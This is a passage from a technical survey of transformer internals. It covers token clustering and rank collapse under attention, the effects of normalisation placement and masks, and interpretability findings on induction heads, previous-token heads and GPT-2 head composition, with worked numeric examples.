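Dovonon and colleagues then tracked the deviation ratio, mean cosine and effective rank through several trained models. These models were small by current standards, and most processed images, using image patches as tokens. In four vision models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, all three measures moved toward collapse with depth, though the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a tiny vision model trained on the smaller CIFAR100, all three moved away from collapse. In Crammed BERT, a BERT-type model that trains in a day on one graphics card, they alternated between moving toward and away from collapse.

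They also separated the changes by type of layer. The table gives four of the models.

| Model | Cosine: attention | Cosine: normalisation | Cosine: feed-forward | Rank: attention | Rank: normalisation | Rank: feed-forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR100) | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.08 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +5.2 |
| ViT-B (ImageNet) | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.01 | −10.2 | +10.4 | −10.3 |
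| DeiT3-L (ImageNet) | +0.21 | −0.17 | +0.12 | −16.9 | +19.2 | −21.1 |
| Crammed BERT (text) | +0.26 | −0.27 | +0.11 | −5.9 | +6.1 | −6.5 |

In all seven unmodified models measured, attention raised the mean cosine and lowered the effective rank, while normalisation raised the rank. Part of the normalisation effect may come from the measure, because normalised vectors have similar lengths and a few long vectors no longer dominate the rank. Feed-forward layers lowered the rank in six of the seven models, so they did not generally counteract attention's effect on it.

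To test the theory, Dovonon and colleagues trained models with the eigenvalues of M confined to one sign. In the tiny CIFAR100 model, the results matched the prediction. With eigenvalues between −1 and 0, attention lowered the cosine by 0.09 and raised the rank by 4.8. With eigenvalues between 0 and 1, it raised the cosine by 0.05 and lowered the rank by 2.9. But in a larger model trained on ImageNet, attention lowered the rank by 5.2 with negative eigenvalues and raised it by 6.2 with positive ones, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

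They suggest the learned scale factors in normalisation are responsible. In a Pre-LN layer, M acts on the normalised copy of each vector, so negative scale factors make the layer behave as if it had −M. When they repeated a single layer 128 times on one image, random negative factors reversed its behaviour. In a Post-LN layer, the scaling comes after the sum, and the layer still behaved as predicted.

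### When tokens approach one another and when they separate

The eigenvalue analysis holds the attention weights fixed. Pham and colleagues let them change as the tokens move, in their continuous model of attention alone, with the same matrices throughout:

dx_i/dt = M Σ_j a_ij x_j

Here W is the query-key matrix, so the score between tokens i and j is x_iᵀ W x_j, and M is the transpose of their value matrix V. The result depends on the matrix

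S = W (Vᵀ)⁻¹ = W M⁻¹

If S is symmetric, the quantity (x_i − x_j)ᵀ S (x_i − x_j) never decreases for any pair of tokens. If S is also positive definite, meaning that vᵀ S v is positive for every nonzero v, this quantity is a squared distance, and no two tokens ever get closer as measured by that distance. If S is instead negative definite, the negative of the quantity is a squared distance, and no two tokens ever get further apart as measured by that distance.

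The sign of M alone therefore doesn't determine whether distances can grow or shrink. If W and M are both the identity, S is the identity and distances cannot shrink. Changing the sign of only one matrix makes S negative, and distances cannot grow. For example, with W = −I and M = I, each token attends most to the tokens least like it and adds copies of their vectors, so the tokens move closer together. Changing both signs makes S positive again.

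The distance in the theorem weights directions unequally. If S is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, the gaps (10, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length by this distance, so two tokens could move from 10 apart to 1 apart in ordinary distance without violating the theorem.

Tokens can also approach one another because their vectors shrink, even if their directions don't align. Pham and colleagues prove that every token shrinks to zero if S is negative definite and W is positive definite. Starting from (1, 0) and (0, 1) with W = I and M = −I, the sum of the two vectors shrinks exponentially, while their difference shrinks much more slowly. After 50 units of time, each vector has a length of about 0.1, and they point in opposite directions.

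If all eigenvalues of M are positive and the tokens start on the same side of a suitable plane through the origin, the token vectors grow in length without bound. When M = λI with λ > 0, dividing every vector by e^(λt) removes this growth, and the rescaled vectors stay within the convex hull of the starting points. In simulations, growing tokens formed a few groups, each moving in its own direction. Tokens within a group can therefore get further apart while their cosine similarity approaches 1.

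### Position encoding and GPT-2 with parts removed

The shrinking result requires W to be positive definite. Pham and colleagues analysed a form of rotary position encoding, used in DeepSeek's attention, that adds to W a term depending on how far apart two tokens are in the sequence. With this term, the condition can fail for some pairs, and in a simulation, tokens that shrank without the term grew with it. They also compared two trained models with normalisation and feed-forward layers removed. Token lengths and the distances between tokens grew faster with the rotary encoding than with fixed position vectors.

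They argue that adding a position vector p_i to each token has little effect, because a change of variables turns the equation back into the original one. But tokens that would otherwise shrink to zero then converge to −p_i, which differs for each position. This model uses the position vectors in every layer, whereas GPT-2 adds them only once, before the first layer.

Trained weights don't satisfy the conditions of the distance theorem. Pham and colleagues made S symmetric by averaging it with its transpose, and found that about half of its eigenvalues were positive in GPT-2 XL, DistilGPT2 and Llama 2 13B. The share was the same in GPT-2 XL with random weights. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether these models bring tokens together. Pham and colleagues expect token vectors to grow longer in such cases, because in their simulations with random matrices the vectors usually did so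 unless both conditions for shrinking held.

To check this, they passed 100-token texts through GPT-2 with its normalisation and feed-forward layers removed. The average length of the token vectors and the average distance between them both grew exponentially with depth, as expected. In the complete model, both rose in the early layers, then levelled off or fell, which they acknowledge departs from the theory. The remaining weights were trained with the removed layers in place, so the stripped model may not show what attention does in the complete one. An average over all tokens also includes the first token, whose vector has very large values that appear in early layers and disappear in late ones, which could explain some of the rise and fall.

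In another experiment, Pham and colleagues constrained the matrices of small models during training so that attention alone would make tokens shrink together, grow apart, or do some of each.

| Constraint on attention | WikiText-103 perplexity (lower is better) | EnWik8 bits per character (lower is better) | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.37 | 1.331 | 71.80% |
| Shrink together | 33.05 | 1.350 | 71.34% |
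| Mixed | 32.78 | 1.345 | 71.60% |
| Grow apart | 32.07 | 1.324 | 71.96% |

The order was the same on all three tasks. The differences were larger than the variation between training runs, but small. The complete models include normalisation and feed-forward layers, so the scores don't show how close the token vectors came to each other in those models.

### Why long vectors turn slowly

Normalisation affects how fast tokens align. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, split each vector into its length r_i and its direction θ_i, with M as the identity and no feed-forward layers. The directions then follow the same equation for every common placement of normalisation, apart from a factor that sets the speed:

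dθ_i/dt = (1/s_i) P_i Σ_j a_ij θ_j

As before, P_i keeps only the part of the attention output perpendicular to the token's vector. In Post-LN, s_i is always 1. In Pre-LN, s_i is r_i, the token's length in the residual stream, because the same perpendicular update turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. A token 30 times as long as its neighbours therefore turns 1/30 as fast under the same update, and the others mostly turn toward it.

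Length also increases as tokens align. When all directions nearly agree, the attention output points almost exactly along each token's own vector, so it lengthens the vector by about 1 per unit of time and barely turns it. After time t, the length is roughly t. For tokens at equal angles with cosine ρ, the gap to full alignment, 1 − ρ, obeys

Post-LN: d(1 − ρ)/dt ≈ −2(1 − ρ), so 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t)

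Pre-LN: d(1 − ρ)/dt ≈ −2(1 − ρ)/t, so 1 − ρ shrinks like 1/t²

The Pre-LN gap shrinks by a factor of 100 between t = 10 and t = 100, while the Post-LN gap shrinks by as much in 2.3 units of time. Rigollet takes this difference as support for the practical view that Pre-LN makes better use of depth.

Pre-LN slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Karagodin and colleagues proved that when M is the identity, tokens with random starting vectors still end in one cluster under Pre-LN if there are fewer than e^β of them. For longer texts, they could not rule out that some token's vector stops growing in length instead.

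Peri-LN, the arrangement in Gemma 3, makes token vectors converge faster in the early layers. The average of many vectors at nearly right angles is short, so rescaling it to length 1 makes attention's update much larger. For 32 tokens at right angles, with starting length 1 and β = 1, the cosine between tokens initially rises at 0.06 per unit of time under Post-LN or Pre-LN and at 0.32 under Peri-LN. Later, convergence slows under Peri-LN, as it does under Pre-LN.

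The 1/t² rate depends on length growing linearly. In transformers with random weights, other researchers have measured growth closer to √t, and Karagodin and colleagues list this mismatch among the limits of their theory. If length grew only like √t while the pull stayed the same, the gap would shrink like e^(−4√t), much faster than 1/t². Karagodin and colleagues trained no models, but they simulated a one-head model with random weights and 512 dimensions, where Post-LN again collapsed tokens faster than Pre-LN.

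### Masks, and collapse before training

Masks can slow the collapse by limiting which tokens can attend to each other. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that, without residual connections, token vectors under masked attention collapse exponentially, but more slowly if the mask is sparse or local. For example, if each token can attend only to itself and the 63 tokens before it, information needs at least 16 layers to travel 1,000 positions, so distant parts of a text take many layers to become alike.

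Wu and colleagues also studied layer normalisation without residual connections. They found that the tokens still collapse exponentially onto one line for some kinds of value matrices but not for others, which refuted an earlier hypothesis that normalisation plays no role in the collapse.

Token vectors can also collapse before training. In *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022), Noci and colleagues found that tokens in a transformer with random starting weights can become nearly identical even with residual connections. According to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), this can happen after only 12 layers. To prevent it, Noci and colleagues proposed multiplying what each layer adds by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers.

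A simplified case shows why the scaling helps. Suppose attention is uniform, so all tokens receive the same addition, and a random M preserves a vector's length on average. Without the scaling, the differences between tokens stay fixed while the squared length of their shared part doubles, on average, at every layer. A starting cosine of 0.1 between tokens then rises to about 0.998 after 12 layers. With the scaling, the squared length of the shared part grows by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, across all layers, and the cosine stays below 0.24 however deep the model is.

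Pre-LN has a similar effect without the explicit factor. As *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) explains, normalising inside the residual branch makes each addition smaller relative to the residual stream. Post-LN normalisation does not have this effect, and in experiments with attention-only Post-LN models, tokens collapsed at large depths.

*Transformers Get Stable* adds another remedy, dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training. It does this separately for each token, so even identical tokens become different. With dropout, the correlation between tokens settled below 1 instead of rising to 1, and the feed-forward layers lowered it.

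Making attention sharper is also only a partial solution, because it can lead to entropy collapse, where each token attends to a few fixed tokens whatever the input is. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes this problem alongside rank collapse. Its theory predicts which starting weights avoid both in a 60-layer BERT-type model. Models with starting weights predicted to lead to either problem did not train.

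### Feed-forward layers and training

A feed-forward layer can magnify a small difference between tokens. Suppose two tokens have values of 1.0 and 1.1 in one dimension, and a neuron adds ten times the amount by which the value exceeds 1.05. The first token stays at 1.0 and the second moves to 1.6, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.6.

Álvarez-López and colleagues also proved that when M is minus the identity and feed-forward layers create the clusters, the number of large clusters in a stable arrangement grows in proportion to √β. But they took the feed-forward weights as given. Training adjusts those weights to reduce a loss, which may favour tokens that are spread out.

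Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) included this training step in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*. Their model has infinitely many tokens on a sphere and a small amount of random noise. One symmetric matrix, which is the same in every layer and is not trained, serves as both the query-key product and M. Each feed-forward layer multiplies a fixed set of features of the token by a weight matrix, and only these weight matrices are trained. Training minimises a loss on the final arrangement of tokens plus a penalty on the size of the weights.

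Without feed-forward layers, attention moves the tokens toward one of two clustered arrangements, centred on the two opposite directions that the attention matrix stretches most. Isobe and colleagues measured how far the tokens were from these arrangements by the gap in energy, Δ. In a deep enough network of depth T, with the best possible feed-forward weights,

Δ(t) ≤ C (e^(−at) + e^(−a(T−t)))

where C and a are positive constants that don't depend on T. The gap can be large in the first and last layers but has to be tiny in between. The tokens cluster early and stay clustered through most of the network, and they can leave the cluster only near the end.

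The penalty on feed-forward weights explains the timing. Attention clusters the tokens without any feed-forward weights, but moving them out of the cluster takes weights, which add to the penalty. If a middle layer pushed the tokens out, attention would pull them back before the end, so the weights would add to the penalty without reducing the loss. A push in the last few layers still affects the loss.

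The upper bound allows tokens to leave the cluster but doesn't guarantee that they will. Isobe and colleagues proved separately that tokens can leave after a single training step. They started with clustered tokens and zero feed-forward weights, then took one step of gradient descent. For a small enough step, they derived a lower bound on Δ that grows exponentially toward the final layer. The tokens stay clustered if the clustered arrangement is already a stationary point of the loss.

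The proof of the plateau also assumes that the tokens start with some bias toward a cluster, and that the loss can vary only a little compared with the penalty on the weights. The second assumption limits how much the feed-forward layers can lower the loss by working against attention, so the plateau is long partly because the penalty discourages large feed-forward weights. The result doesn't apply to a model in which large feed-forward weights in every layer lower the loss by more than they add to the penalty.

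Isobe and colleagues also simulated 64 tokens on a circle and trained the feed-forward weights fully. At their standard settings, all 20 runs showed clustering, a plateau and a final escape, even without noise. Increasing the depth from 40 to 120 lengthened the plateau but not the clustering or escape phases. Strong noise weakened the clustering and the plateau. When the tokens started at random positions, the pattern appeared only if they settled early into a single cluster.

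Tokens can escape the cluster in this sense without moving apart. In one experiment, the loss was lower when tokens pointed at right angles to the original cluster. A tight cluster that turns toward the new direction also increases Δ, even if its tokens stay together. In another experiment, the tokens together had to predict a set of words, and they spread out in the last layers. The spread was sharper when the vectors representing the words pointed in more varied directions.

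## How earlier layers decide which tokens attention brings together

Most of the clustering theorems assume that every layer compares tokens in the same way. In a trained model, each head compares tokens in its own way, and from the second layer on, it compares vectors that earlier heads and feed-forward layers have changed. A token can therefore give nearly all its attention to a token with an unrelated embedding and almost none to an exact copy of itself.

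### The stream after two heads

Suppose a head in an early layer has attention weights a_ij and value-output map M_1, and a head in a later layer has weights b_ij and map M_2. Leave out normalisation and feed-forward layers. The earlier head adds

u_i = Σ_k a_ik M_1 x_k

to token i, so the later head's input is x_i + u_i. After both heads, the vector of token i is

x_i + Σ_k a_ik M_1 x_k + Σ_j b_ij M_2 x_j + Σ_k c_ik M_2 M_1 x_k, where c_ik = Σ_j b_ij a_jk

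These terms are the starting embedding, the earlier head's addition, what the later head drew from other tokens' embeddings, and what it drew from the earlier head's additions to those tokens. In the last term, information moves from token k to token j and then to token i. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair of heads a virtual attention head. If each head gives 0.8 of its attention to the preceding token and 0.2 to the token itself, the pair gives 0.64 to the token two places back, although neither head attends to it directly.

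The later head's scores split in the same way. Before the division by √d_h, the score of token j for token i is

(W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) + (W_Q u_i)·(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)·(W_K u_j) + (W_Q u_i)·(W_K u_j)

Only (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) compares the original embeddings. The other terms contain something the earlier head added, and any of them can outweigh that comparison.

Elhage and colleagues named the three ways in which an earlier head can affect a later one:

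- In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the query of the attending token. For example, if a text contains "A B" and "B C" and ends in A, one head can copy B into the last A, and a later head can use that B as its query to reach C.
- In K-composition, the earlier head changes the key of the attended token, so a later head can attend to it for a reason that its embedding does not contain.
- In V-composition, the earlier head changes what the attended token passes on. This produces the virtual attention head.

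*The Communication Map of a Transformer* estimates from the weights alone how strongly each pair of heads can interact. For K-composition, the measure is

‖W_Qᵀ W_K M_1‖ / (‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖ ‖M_1‖)

where ‖·‖ is the same matrix norm as in CKA. For heads with random orientations, the square of this measure averages 1/d. In GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of head pairs were at least two standard deviations above chance for K-composition and 34 per cent were at least two below. For Q-composition the shares were 61 and 27 per cent, but for V-composition only 25 per cent were above and 65 per cent were below. Earlier heads in this model are therefore better placed to change where later heads attend than what they copy. The weights show which connections are possible, not how much a given text uses them.

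The original embedding persists through the layers. In the same model, feed-forward neurons align more strongly with the embeddings in later layers. The share of neurons whose alignment is above chance, minus the share whose alignment is below it, rises from 8 percentage points in the first layer to 88 in the last.

### The pattern "A B … A"

Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again. B is then a good guess for the next token, even if A and B never occurred together in training. An induction head predicts B by attending from the second A to the B that followed the first A and copying it.

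An induction head attends to B, the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token A. An earlier head first has to add information about the preceding token to B's vector. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that an attention score depends only on the attending and the attended token, so comparing their embeddings can't identify the token before B.

Take the text "A B C A" after a start-of-text token. Each token vector has three entries for its own letter and three that are empty at first. The earlier head attends only to the preceding token, and M_1 copies that token's letter into the empty entries, as a mark of what came before. The start token has zeros in all six entries. After the earlier head, the vectors are:

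| Token | A | B | C | after A | after B | after C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The later head builds its queries from the letter entries and its keys from the marks, scaled so that a match scores 8. The start token scores 4 with every query and adds nothing to the output. (Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads attend to the first token and do nothing when the current token has not appeared before.) At the second A, the query matches only B, which has the mark "after A", so B gets 98 per cent of the attention. The first A gets 0.03 per cent, even though it has the same embedding as the second A.

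M_2 determines whether the second A then moves closer to B. If M_2 copies B's letter into the same entries, the cosine between the second A and B rises from 0 to 0.40, and their distance falls from 2 to 1.73. If it copies the letter into three spare entries that only the prediction step uses, the cosine stays near 0 and the distance rises to 2.2. The model predicts B in both cases.

Without the earlier head, B has no mark, and its key is zero. The later head then gives 93 per cent of its attention to the start token and 2 per cent to B, so it copies almost nothing.

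Trained models contain heads that work this way. Elhage and colleagues tested the induction heads of a two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times, so ordinary word statistics could not help. The heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses the string "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", where "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Two heads in the second layer attended from a later "D" to the first "urs", and a head in the first layer attended mainly to the preceding token.

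In GPT-2 small, *Talking Heads* traces K-composition from head L4H11 to the induction head L5H5. (L4H11 is head 11 in layer 4, counting both from 0.) L4H11 attends almost entirely to the preceding token. Without using any text, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranks L4H11 as the strongest K-composition partner of every induction head in the model.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to complete such patterns. The learned weights concentrated on four simple operations. Three of them make up the copying mechanism: attending to the preceding position, matching the current token with the token that the earlier head copied, and reading out what the later head retrieved. The fourth stored fixed pairs of tokens from training. In a three-layer model, any two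 of the three heads could form the mechanism, and the random starting weights determined which two did.

### Removing the earlier write

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested three models on texts of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B appears once and the last token is A. Xu counted a prediction as correct if B was the model's top guess. Xu then zeroed the output of the heads that attend to the preceding token and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

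| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The result is clearest in Pythia, where removing the marks eliminated correct answers and removing other heads did not. In OLMoE, removing randomly chosen heads also caused much of the drop. All the baselines are low because the pair appears only once among hundreds of unrelated tokens. Each model was tested on 2,000 texts, so 1 per cent is 20 correct answers, whereas guessing would produce almost none.

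Several previous-token heads can supply the information about the preceding token that induction heads use. In a 124-million-parameter model with 16.1 per cent accuracy, removing individual induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points each, while removing individual previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point each.

The backup is also visible in GPT-2 small when L4H11 writes the wrong mark. The model had to repeat the string "ninja turtle pirate", and after "ninja" it gave "turtle" a probability of 99 per cent. Redirecting L4H11's attention so that "pirate" received the mark "after ninja" changed little on its own. Doubling the head's output as well raised "pirate" to 65 per cent and lowered "turtle" to 26 per cent. This is more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the prediction shifted to the word that received the mark.

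*The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a broader test of GPT-2 small on 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model's loss is much lower on the copy, and the size of that improvement measures how well the model copies from earlier text. Fixing the outputs of 30 strongly connected heads at their averages removed 94.7 per cent of the improvement, versus 1.9 per cent for comparable random sets of heads. The five induction heads among the 30 accounted for 60.8 per cent on their own. The other 25 heads matter jointly, but the test doesn't show which of them supply marks.

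### A head that avoids its own token

The later head in "A B … A" matches identical tokens. Head L1H5 in GPT-2 small instead attends to tokens with related meanings but not to identical ones. "Cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", "red" to "green" and "blue", and "Monday" to "Tuesday". "Red" gives little attention to itself, to other copies of "red" or to spellings such as "RED". If a text has no related word, the head attends to the start token.

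The head's score for tokens i and j is x_iᵀ W x_j, where W = W_Qᵀ W_K. The symmetric part of W, S = (W + Wᵀ)/2, is enough to reproduce the pattern. A token's score with itself is

xᵀ S x = Σ_m λ_m (p_m · x)²

where the λ_m are the eigenvalues of S and the p_m are its eigenvectors, each of length 1. A direction with a negative eigenvalue lowers this score, and it lowers it most for tokens that extend far along that direction.

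The head can favour similar tokens over identical ones. Suppose the first entry of a token's vector represents being a colour, the second being red and the third being blue, so that "red" is (2, 1, 0) and "blue" is (2, 0, 1). If S is diagonal with entries 1, −1 and −1, "red" scores 4 with "blue" but only 4 − 1 = 3 with itself. A word with zeros in all three entries scores 0 with either. The positive eigenvalue raises the score between words in the same category, and the negative ones lower it when the specific colour also matches.

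Setting the negative eigenvalues to 0 in this example gives "red" a score of 4 with both itself and "blue". Multiplying them by −0.5 instead gives "red" a score of 4.5 with itself, above its score with "blue". The same changes to L1H5 made tokens score higher with themselves and kept the groups by meaning in place. This intervention is better evidence than the number of negative eigenvalues, because 33 of the 64 eigenvalues in the analysis were negative, and about half would also be negative in a random symmetric matrix.

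L1H5's scores also peaked at a similarity of about 0.95 between token vectors, not at 1. Most pairs had similarities between 0.6 and 0.9, so the peak's exact location is uncertain.

L1H5 compares embeddings after the first feed-forward layer has changed them, so which words it matches as related depends on those changes. Replacing that layer's output with its average disrupted the head's attention pattern, but doing the same to the position vectors or the first attention layer's output had almost no effect.

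### Finding the previous token

The "after A" mark requires a head that attends to the preceding token, and that head needs position information. When ten neighbouring positions share one averaged position vector, GPT-2 small still gives nearly the same output, and L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 still attend to the preceding token. These heads therefore don't seem to rely on matching the learned vectors of, say, positions 15 and 14, though a GPT-2 head could in principle do so.

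Earlier heads and the causal mask provide information about the order of neighbouring tokens. Some early heads spread their attention roughly evenly over all tokens up to the current one. Suppose positions 1 to 10 share one position vector and positions 11 to 20 share another. An even average at position 14 contains 4/14, or 29 per cent, of the second vector, and at position 15 it contains 5/15, or 33 per cent. The two tokens start with the same position vector, but after the early head their vectors differ in a way that depends on their order. In GPT-2 small, the position information in the residual stream forms a helix before and after the first layer. The two helices occupy almost the same few dimensions but have different shapes.

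L2H2 uses this information indirectly. Its scores rise with position, but the mask removes all later tokens, and the head gives a low score to tokens that match the current one, much as L1H5 does. For the token at position 15, position 14 therefore scores highest. The method fails when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the head then gives the preceding token a low score too.

L4H11 attends to the preceding token much more precisely than L2H2 and L3H3. On average, its second most attended relative position gets about a hundredth as much attention as the preceding token, compared with a third in the other two heads. L4H11 appears to combine the output of at least six less precise heads in layers 1 to 3. Blurring the position information just before L4H11 did little damage, but blurring it just before L2H2 did a lot. Blocking every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in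 layers 0 to 3 disrupted L4H11's pattern.

For the second A to attend to B, heads at several depths have to work in sequence. Some spread position information, others roughly identify the preceding token, L4H11 sharpens that identification and writes the mark, and an induction head matches it.

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separated the two kinds of matching. They subtracted the average over all tokens from each token vector, then split the result into an average for its position and a remainder. This also splits the attention scores into terms, like the scores after two heads. In the example heads they plotted, the position parts produced attention to neighbouring tokens, and the remainders produced attention to identical tokens and to the tokens that followed them.

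The position part is large in GPT-2. Averaged over layers, its largest singular value was 84 per cent as large as that of the full set of vectors, compared with 14 per cent in Llama 2 on the same web text. Nearby tokens in GPT-2 can therefore have similar vectors because of their positions, regardless of the words.

Copying also depends on a few directions that carry position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* selects two directions in each of six models from those that many heads use, choosing ones that carry much more position than word content. Deleting them at every layer removed 82 to 96 per cent of the copying improvement. The loss on ordinary text rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the three GPT-2 models. It rose by 8.6 nats in Pythia-6.9B, close to the loss from random guessing (about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000), so the Pythia result is weak evidence about copying in particular.

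### The same word in different contexts

The first attention layer begins to separate two copies of "bank" that occur in different texts. Suppose "bank" is (1, 0, 0), and attention adds (0, 0.5, 0) in a text about rivers and (0, 0, 0.5) in a text about loans. The cosine between the copies falls from 1 to 0.8. The feed-forward layer can then separate them further. If it raises any second or third entry above 0.25 by four times the excess, the copies become (1, 1.5, 0) and (1, 0, 1.5), with a cosine of 0.31.

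The earlier head also separates copies of a token within one text. In "A B C A", it lowers the cosine similarity between the two A's from 1 to 0.71 because they follow different tokens.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the effect of context after one layer in six models that use rotary position encoding, in which copies of a token start out with identical vectors. For each model, they took 2,000 texts, 40 ending in each of 50 frequent tokens, and recorded the last token's vector after every layer. For each text and layer, they counted how many other texts had a last-layer vector closer to the text's vector at that layer than its own last-layer vector was.

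If the first layer did not use context, all 40 texts ending in the same token would have the same vector after it, and on average half of the other 39 texts' final vectors would be closer to it than a text's own final vector. By cosine, the actual share was 36.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 25.3 per cent in Gemma-7B. Among texts ending in a different token, only 5.8 and 5.9 per cent were closer. The vector therefore measurably reflects context after one layer, but it still identifies the token much better than the text around it.

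Mudarisov and colleagues also removed the component of each vector along the last token's embedding. In all six models, the first-layer vector was still closer by cosine to its own final vector than to the average alternative. In Qwen2.5-7B, that pattern appeared only at layer 13 when measured by Euclidean distance. Information about the word can remain in other directions, so removing this component doesn't completely isolate context. The researchers didn't measure vectors before the first layer or separate the effects of attention and feed-forward layers.

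The first layer can also change a vector greatly without separating copies of a word. Song and Zhong passed 512 random tokens through GPT-2. After the first layer, the average vector was 10.92 times as long as before, and its cosine with the starting vector was close to 0. The starting vector could still be part of the result, because adding a much longer vector at right angles to it would also give a cosine near 0. If the result were 10.92 times as long as the starting vector, the cosine between them would be 0.09, and the starting vector would supply less than 1 per cent of the result's squared length.

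The experiment doesn't show how much of this change came from context. Replacing the first attention layer's output with its average barely affected L1H5, which suggests that an important part of what the first feed-forward layer adds depends on the token alone. That part is the same for every copy of a token, so it makes the copies more alike in direction.

Suppose "dog" appears in two texts, and its embedding has length 1. The feed-forward layer adds the same vector of length 10.7 to both copies, and context adds a different vector of length 2 to each, with all these vectors at right angles. Each copy is then 85 degrees from its starting embedding, but the two copies are only 15 degrees apart. Context has to add much more in later layers before the copies differ as clearly as Ethayarajh found in the upper layers of GPT-2.

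## How to isolate attention's share of the change

If two tokens are closer after layer 10 than after layer 9, attention may have contributed little to the change. The feed-forward layer may have added the same long vector to both, as in the "dog" example, or the vectors may only have changed length. To separate these causes, we need recordings from inside the layer and often experiments that change what attention does.

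### Recording the stream inside a layer

In a Pre-LN model, let u_i be everything that one layer's attention heads add to token i, and let v_i be what the feed-forward layer adds. The token's vector then passes through three states:

x_i → x_i + u_i → x_i + u_i + v_i

Software for inspecting models usually provides all three states, often named resid_pre, resid_mid and resid_post. We compute the similarity of each pair of tokens in each state. The change from the first state to the second is due to attention, and the change from the second to the third is due to the feed-forward layer. If only the final state and the feed-forward layer's output v_i are available, subtracting v_i from the final state gives the middle one. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) uses this subtraction to identify which learned features a feed-forward layer changed.

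In a Pre-LN model, it also helps to compute similarities for the normalised copies that each sublayer receives. In a Post-LN model, we need separate recordings for the normalisation step. Pythia models run attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel on the same input, so no part of the model receives x_i + u_i, though we can still calculate it.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* applied this method in the middle layers, where the effective rank of a multiple-choice prompt is lowest. Attention raised the effective rank and the feed-forward layer lowered it in all six settings. Dovonon and colleagues had found that attention lowered the rank in all seven of their unmodified models. Both results can be right because the newer study subtracts the prompt's average vector before measuring rank. A shift that all tokens share lowers the uncentred rank but doesn't change the centred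 rank.

### Splitting the change for one pair

For tokens i and j, let D = x_i − x_j, u = u_i − u_j and v = v_i − v_j. The squared distance between the tokens changes by

attention: 2 D·u + ‖u‖²

feed-forward: 2 (D + u)·v + ‖v‖²

As with a single update, a step narrows the gap only if the first term, the cross term, is negative and larger in magnitude than the squared length.

Suppose x_1 = (3, 1) and x_2 = (1, 3). Attention adds (0, 1) to x_1 and (1, 0) to x_2, and then the feed-forward layer adds (2, 0) to x_1 and (0, 2) to x_2.

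| Step | Cross term | Squared length | Squared distance | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | 8 | 0.60 |
| Attention | −8 | +2 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Feed-forward | +8 | +8 | 18 | 0.69 |

Attention halved the distance between the tokens, and the feed-forward layer then tripled it. Comparing the tokens only at the start and end of the layer would show just the net change, in which they moved apart and turned slightly toward each other.

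With several heads, the squared length contains products between different heads' updates. Each head h still has a well-defined share, (2D + u)·u^h, where u^h is the difference between what head h adds to the two tokens. These shares add up exactly to attention's total.

A similar split applies to the dot product, which determines the cosine once we divide by the new lengths:

(x_i + u_i)·(x_j + u_j) = x_i·x_j + x_i·u_j + u_i·x_j + u_i·u_j

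In the example this is 6 + 3 + 3 + 0. The two middle terms are large when each token receives a vector similar to the other's old vector, as happens when the tokens attend to each other and M preserves direction. The last term is large when both tokens receive similar vectors, for instance from the same attention sink. Both cases raise the cosine, but only the first fits the description of tokens attracting each other.

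These splits give attention's direct share. The feed-forward layer computed its output from (3, 2) and (2, 3). Without attention, it would have received (3, 1) and (1, 3) and might have added something else. Any resulting change in its output is part of attention's total effect, and measuring that change requires running the model again.

A feed-forward layer's response to attention's output is easiest to predict before training. Dawes and colleagues note that a wide feed-forward layer with random weights preserves the order of similarities, so the token pairs most alike at its input are also most alike at its output. After training, the layer can strengthen, weaken or redirect the pattern that attention produced.

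### The angle and length of an update

Two numbers describe how an update affects a single token. One is the cosine between the update and the stream it joins, cos(u_i, x_i), and the other is the length ratio r = ‖u_i‖ / ‖x_i‖. If φ is the angle between update and stream, the token turns by an angle θ, where

tan θ = r sin φ / (1 + r cos φ)

An update at a right angle to a token's residual stream vector rotates that vector by about 11 degrees if the update is a fifth as long as the vector, and by about 1 degree if it is a fiftieth as long.

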